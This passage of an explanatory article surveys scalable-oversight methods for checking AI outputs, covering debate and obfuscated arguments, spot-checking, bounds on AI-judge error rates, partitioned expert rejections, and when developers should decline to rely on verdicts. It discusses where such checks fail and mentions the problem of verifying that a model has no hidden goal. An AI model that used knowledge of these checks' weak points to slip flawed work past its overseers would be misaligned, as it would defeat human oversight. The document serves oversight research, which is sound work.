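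Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of debate addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can find it. For example, a quick test can show that a huge number is not prime without revealing its factors. One debater, Alice, could still claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that no range contains a factor. To find the false statement, the other debater, Bob, would have to factor the number, which may be infeasible. This version lets Bob assign a probability to each statement instead of finding the flaw. Bob can then defeat a fragile argument by slightly doubting many of its parts, so this version also rejects some correct arguments.

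Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a single AI system and have people spot-check its work. If changing up to a share *r* of the human answers never alters the conclusion, roughly 1/*r* checks are enough, ignoring technical factors. They suggest making fragile tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. These changes would remove random errors but not systematic ones.

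Nobody has shown how many important tasks are robust enough. An early experiment in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) used 50 images the researchers had selected for robustness, so it can't be used to estimate this number.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc avoid choosing *μ* by setting a limit on errors for each claim. A person makes a series of checks and accepts the claim only if enough of them pass. Suppose that each check exposes a false claim at least half the time, and that people carry out a check wrongly at most 2% of the time. A false claim then passes each check at most 52% of the time, and passes five in a row less than 4% of the time. If the AI system answers adequately, a true claim passes all five checks about 90% of the time but would pass all 20 in a longer series only about 67% of the time, so requiring more passes also means rejecting more true claims.

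Before setting a limit on errors, someone has to establish how often a check would expose a false claim. This is possible for a conference schedule, where a person can check randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. Nobody knows how to do it for the claim that an AI model has no hidden goal.

### Limits on a judge's error rates

Researchers can also use limits when they estimate how many of an AI system's answers are wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of verdicts from an AI judge. It uses the human labels to calculate one range for how often the judge flags real failures and another for how often it flags good answers. It then finds the failure rate that best fits all the data while keeping the judge's two rates within those ranges.

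This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods without such limits. Using separate ranges for verdicts with different levels of confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

Shen and colleagues chose the ranges to have only a 75% probability of containing the true rate. They also analysed a simpler case, in which researchers fix each rate at a single value, and found that a wrong value causes bias that more data cannot remove. When failures are rare, this bias depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If 5% of answers are failures, a small mistake about the false-alarm rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal mistake about the detection rate.

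The method assumes that the human labels and the judge's verdicts cover the same kind of answers. For uncheckable cases, researchers would have to choose the ranges without labels and should probably report every result the ranges allow. In the earlier Rogan–Gladen example, evaluators accepted 80% of answers. If they accept between 90% and 98% of right answers and between 30% and 60% of wrong ones, the share of right answers could be anywhere from

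(0.80 − 0.60) / (0.98 − 0.60) ≈ 53% to (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) ≈ 83%.

A developer who needs at least half of the answers to be right could act on this range, but one who needs 70% could not.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can give the right answer, but each can reliably reject some wrong ones. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such rejections.

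Each question has *K* possible answers, with one expert for each. The researchers pick an expert at random and ask whether that expert's answer is the right one. If the expert says no, they record whether the AI system avoided the rejected answer. A system that is right always avoids it, while a system that is wrong chooses it with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If the system avoids the rejected answer on a share *q* of these questions, then

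accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options and *q* = 90%, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

A rejection contains less information than a right answer, so researchers need more rejections to estimate accuracy with the same precision. They need almost four times as many at 70% accuracy with four options, and 71 times as many at 20% accuracy with 16 options. Errors in *q* are also multiplied. If *q* is off by 2 percentage points, the estimated accuracy is off by 6 points with four options and by 30 points with 16.

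In five tests on multiple-choice questions, Yin and colleagues collected enough rejections to match the precision of ordinary labels. On average, their estimates came within 2 to 4 points of the accuracy calculated from all the right answers. Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from known answers instead of asking experts, so the tests show that the formula works but don't show whether experts reject answers reliably.

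The method could make it possible to check some cases that are hard only because they are too broad for one person. It needs experts who reject only wrong answers and a list of options that includes the right one. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when people can no longer give reliable feedback of either kind.

### Predict, limit or decline

A prediction is more useful than a limit when the new cases resemble measured ones, or when researchers have tested what causes the errors. Researchers can use a prediction to correct the results, but if they know only that the error rate is at most 10%, they can't tell whether to expect 1% or 10%.

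A limit is enough when a few errors would be tolerable wherever they occurred. Buhl and colleagues describe an AI agent that does research in an offline data centre, which its developers reset after a fixed period, such as 12 hours. They assume that every remaining error is the most harmful one possible and ask whether so few errors could still cause an unacceptable outcome. This approach doesn't require developers to know which verdicts are wrong, but it does require a defensible *ε*, an estimate of *k* and arguments that don't depend on a handful of answers. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument this way.

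The required limit depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that wrongly approving an AI model would do 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly holding back a safe one. Approval then makes sense only if its chance of being wrong is below about 0.1%. Supporting that limit would take 3,000 error-free checks on similar approvals, or 150,000 if the approvals in question could be 50 times as common as in the sample. Even 3,000 checks are impossible to obtain for cases that humans cannot check.

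When neither a prediction nor a limit is good enough, developers should not rely on the judgement. They can hold the model back, restrict what it can do, or replace part of the question with one that a machine can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest. Before they see the verdict, developers should decide what error rate they can accept. If they instead lower *ε* whenever the procedure stops approving useful work, as Irving's second reply would allow, they will rarely decline to rely on the judgements, however unreliable those are.
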